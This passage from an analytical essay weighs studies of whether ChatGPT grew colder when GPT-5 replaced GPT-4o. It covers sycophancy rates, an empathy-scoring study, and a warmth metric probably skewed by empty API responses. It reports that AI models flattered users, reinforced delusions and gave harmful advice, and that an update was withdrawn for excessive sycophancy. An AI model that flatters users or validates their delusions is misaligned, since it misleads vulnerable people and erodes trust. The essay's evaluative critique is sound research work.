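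Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested the versions on the ChatGPT website itself. The language model Kimi K2 played a trusting user in 20-turn conversations, many of which began with a conspiracy theory or signs of mania. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and gave each instance of sycophancy in the replies 1 to 3 points. The three measures use different units but point in the same direction:

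| Source | Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | responses with a sycophancy problem | 9% | 2% |
| OpenAI | score on fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | points per turn on the website | 1.66 | 0.78 |

The two graders in the third study often disagreed about sycophancy, and their scores for individual turns had a correlation of only 0.21. But the main results were the same with either grader, or with GPT-5 as the judge. The drop in sycophancy is the best-supported finding about this version change.

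Kirgis and colleagues also ran the same 14 conversation openings through the API (the interface for programs), using the models that OpenAI provides there to match ChatGPT. Their score was the total points for four unwanted behaviors: sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice. GPT-4o scored 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 on the website, while GPT-5 scored 2.26 on the website. The difference between interfaces for GPT-4o (5.3 points) was therefore about as large as the difference between versions on the website (5.1). GPT-5's score hardly depended on the interface. These figures are rough because each condition had only 14 conversations, but a comparison through the API, such as Surge AI's, may not measure the change that ChatGPT users experienced.

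In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much unwanted behavior as desirable behavior on these prompts. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio. OpenAI had responded to the backlash by announcing a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5, so later tests may not have measured the model that people complained about in the first days.

### An empathy score that stayed the same

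Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, argue that users misidentified what they had lost. A clinical psychologist scripted 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. Three models went through each script five times, producing 2,100 responses, and an automatic judge scored every response from 1 to 10 on six dimensions. Three of them matter most here:

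| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not significant, but those in the other two measures were. Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change, and that users felt a shift from a cautious model that missed crises to an alert one that sometimes says too much.

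There is enough data to make a drop of even a quarter of a point on the empathy scale unlikely. If we treat the 70 conversations per model as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini runs from about −0.13 to 0.33.

But the scale may not measure the difference that users meant. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which leaves little room to distinguish a sympathetic friend from a sympathetic professional. Crisis detection also had high averages, but models can fail badly at it. In one scenario, a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, and GPT-4o's average fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns. The empathy scores seem to include few such failures. The judge's definition of empathy covers attunement to the user's feelings, validating them and reflecting them back, and a model can do all of this in a rather formal voice.

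The system prompt is a bigger problem because it told every model to provide emotional support and to "be warm, helpful, and honest" about its limitations. Keeman and Keeman call this prompt minimal and say it measures default behavior. But if GPT-5 had become less warm by default and could still be warm on request, this prompt would hide the change.

The study also didn't test the versions at the center of the protest. OpenAI's system card lists gpt-5-main, the fast model in ChatGPT, as GPT-4o's successor. The GPT-5-mini in the API is a small reasoning model, which OpenAI lists as the successor to o4-mini. Keeman and Keeman included o4-mini only because of a configuration error, but comparing it with GPT-5-mini is the closest their study comes to comparing successive versions. Free users may have used a mini model after reaching their limit, but people who complained about the main model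 were using a different model from GPT-5-mini.

The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, a year before the switch to GPT-5. OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT during that year, and withdrew one update in spring 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The warmth that users missed in August 2025 may have come from updates made after the version in the study. This could also help explain why Findeis and colleagues' judge rated GPT-5-Chat slightly friendlier than GPT-4o, since their version of GPT-4o was from November 2024.

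All the scores come from EmpathyC, a platform owned by the first author's company. Keeman and Keeman disclose the ownership and say that nobody has yet validated the platform's scores against human experts. They recommend that developers run psychological safety tests before retiring a model, which is the kind of test EmpathyC performs. But they had expected GPT-4o to score higher on empathy, and they published the result that contradicted them.

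Keeman and Keeman's explanation of what users felt is less well supported than their scores. No users rated the responses, so the study can't show that better crisis detection feels like coldness. They also suggest that GPT-4o was less predictable and therefore produced more memorable moments of empathy. But its empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The significant differences in variability they report were in other dimensions.

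Given these problems, we can conclude only that, when asked to be warm, a small GPT-5 model got about the same empathy scores from one automatic judge as an older GPT-4o did, so ChatGPT could still have become less warm.

### A warmth score of zero

Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, found what looks like the strongest evidence for the complaint. They sent 81 prompts meant to bring out a persona to nine OpenAI models and computed a warmth score from word lists:

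$$W = 0.4\,E + 0.3\,P + 0.3\,M$$

Here $E$ stands for empathy words, $P$ for personal pronouns and $M$ for emotional expressions, each scaled from 0 to 1. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average length | Warmth | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 804 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 1,018 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| o3 | 363 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

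The paper treats these scores as objective support for what users reported, but an average length of 8 is hard to believe. If the unit is characters, the average response was shorter than "I'm so sorry". If it is words, GPT-5's answers to 81 prompts about feelings, creativity and ideas were on average shorter than a typical sentence. Even a curt reply such as "I can't help you" contains two personal pronouns, which would raise the warmth score. An empty reply would score zero on warmth and probably on formality too. One response of 648 characters and 80 blank ones would average 8 characters.

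In the API, "gpt-5" is a reasoning model, while OpenAI offers ChatGPT's non-reasoning model as "gpt-5-chat-latest". A reasoning model produces hidden tokens before its visible answer, and these count toward any output limit. OpenAI warns developers that a model can reach the limit before it has written anything visible, which results in a blank response.

One developer reported in a forum post, *Gpt-5 Responses API*, that hundreds of calls to GPT-5 had returned errors or empty text, although the usage data showed the model had generated tokens. Another developer, LA, reported in *GPT4o to GPT-5-MINI API Implementation Issues, Inquiry* getting blank replies after switching a program from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini. The proposed solution was to remove the token limits.

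The table fits this explanation, since the three reasoning models have the three shortest average responses. Most likely, nearly all of GPT-5's responses failed and its score of zero is unrelated to coldness. Only the raw responses or the call settings could confirm this.

AI models did most of the work on the paper, including all the data analysis. The paper opens with a notice that reviewers had criticized "implausible API probe results". Shang and Liu attribute this criticism to hallucinations by AI reviewers, but the reviewers were probably right about GPT-5's scores.

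The warmth score looks doubtful even if we leave out the two GPT-5 models. GPT-4o, which users missed for its warmth, scored half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo and lower than o3. GPT-4.1-mini scored highest, at 0.19. If word lists captured what people meant by warmth, we would expect GPT-4o to be near the top.

Blank responses would distort other kinds of persona distance too. A classifier could easily tell an empty text from a normal one, and the embedding distance between the two would probably be large. Researchers can avoid this by counting empty and incomplete responses before calculating distances. This check takes little effort because the API labels a response as incomplete when the model hits its limit.

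### What the measures left out

In blinded ratings, GPT-5 came across as more professional and less flattering than GPT-4o, and two other measures confirmed the drop in flattery. Keeman and Keeman's scores showed a change in how models respond to danger, but not between the versions most users were comparing. Shang and Liu's probe probably detected a token limit. None of these measures shows how the change felt to someone who had talked to GPT-4o for months.

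Small differences in how often a model does something are easier to notice after long use. At the rates Surge AI found, an evaluator comparing one pair of responses would see a sycophancy problem at most 11% of the time. Someone who received 200 responses from each version would see about 18 such problems with GPT-4o and four with GPT-5. Long use also makes it easier to notice a change in how often a model gives compliments that the user enjoys. A regular user can be right about a change that most one-time evaluators would miss.

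People can also form a relationship with a model quickly. The Star's *The day ChatGPT went cold* (2025) describes Markus Schmidt, a composer in Paris who first used ChatGPT in July 2025 to identify flowers. He was soon discussing childhood traumas with it, weeks before the switch. The paid evaluators had no such history with either version.

These tests also leave out memory. Some users complained that GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so earlier conversations wouldn't affect later ones, and the other studies used the API. Their results can't show whether a model that knew a user's history would have seemed just as different.

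Users also knew, or soon learned, that OpenAI had replaced the model without giving them a choice, and anger about that could make the same sentence sound colder. The blinded evaluators' near-even preferences are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because the evaluators also differed from the protesters in their history with the model and possibly in their tastes.

OpenAI could have tested these explanations against each other, because subscribers had access to both versions in ChatGPT for six months. It could have recruited volunteers who missed GPT-4o, hidden the model's name, and randomly assigned them a version each week, leaving their memory and settings unchanged. Each week, the volunteers would have rated the model's warmth and guessed which version they had. If they consistently rated GPT-4o as warmer with the name hidden, the difference would have to come from the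 responses. If their ratings differed only when the name was visible, their knowledge of the switch would be the better explanation.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in early A/B tests on real ChatGPT traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The GPT-5 system card gives no results from those tests on warmth, or on whether users felt they were talking to someone new.
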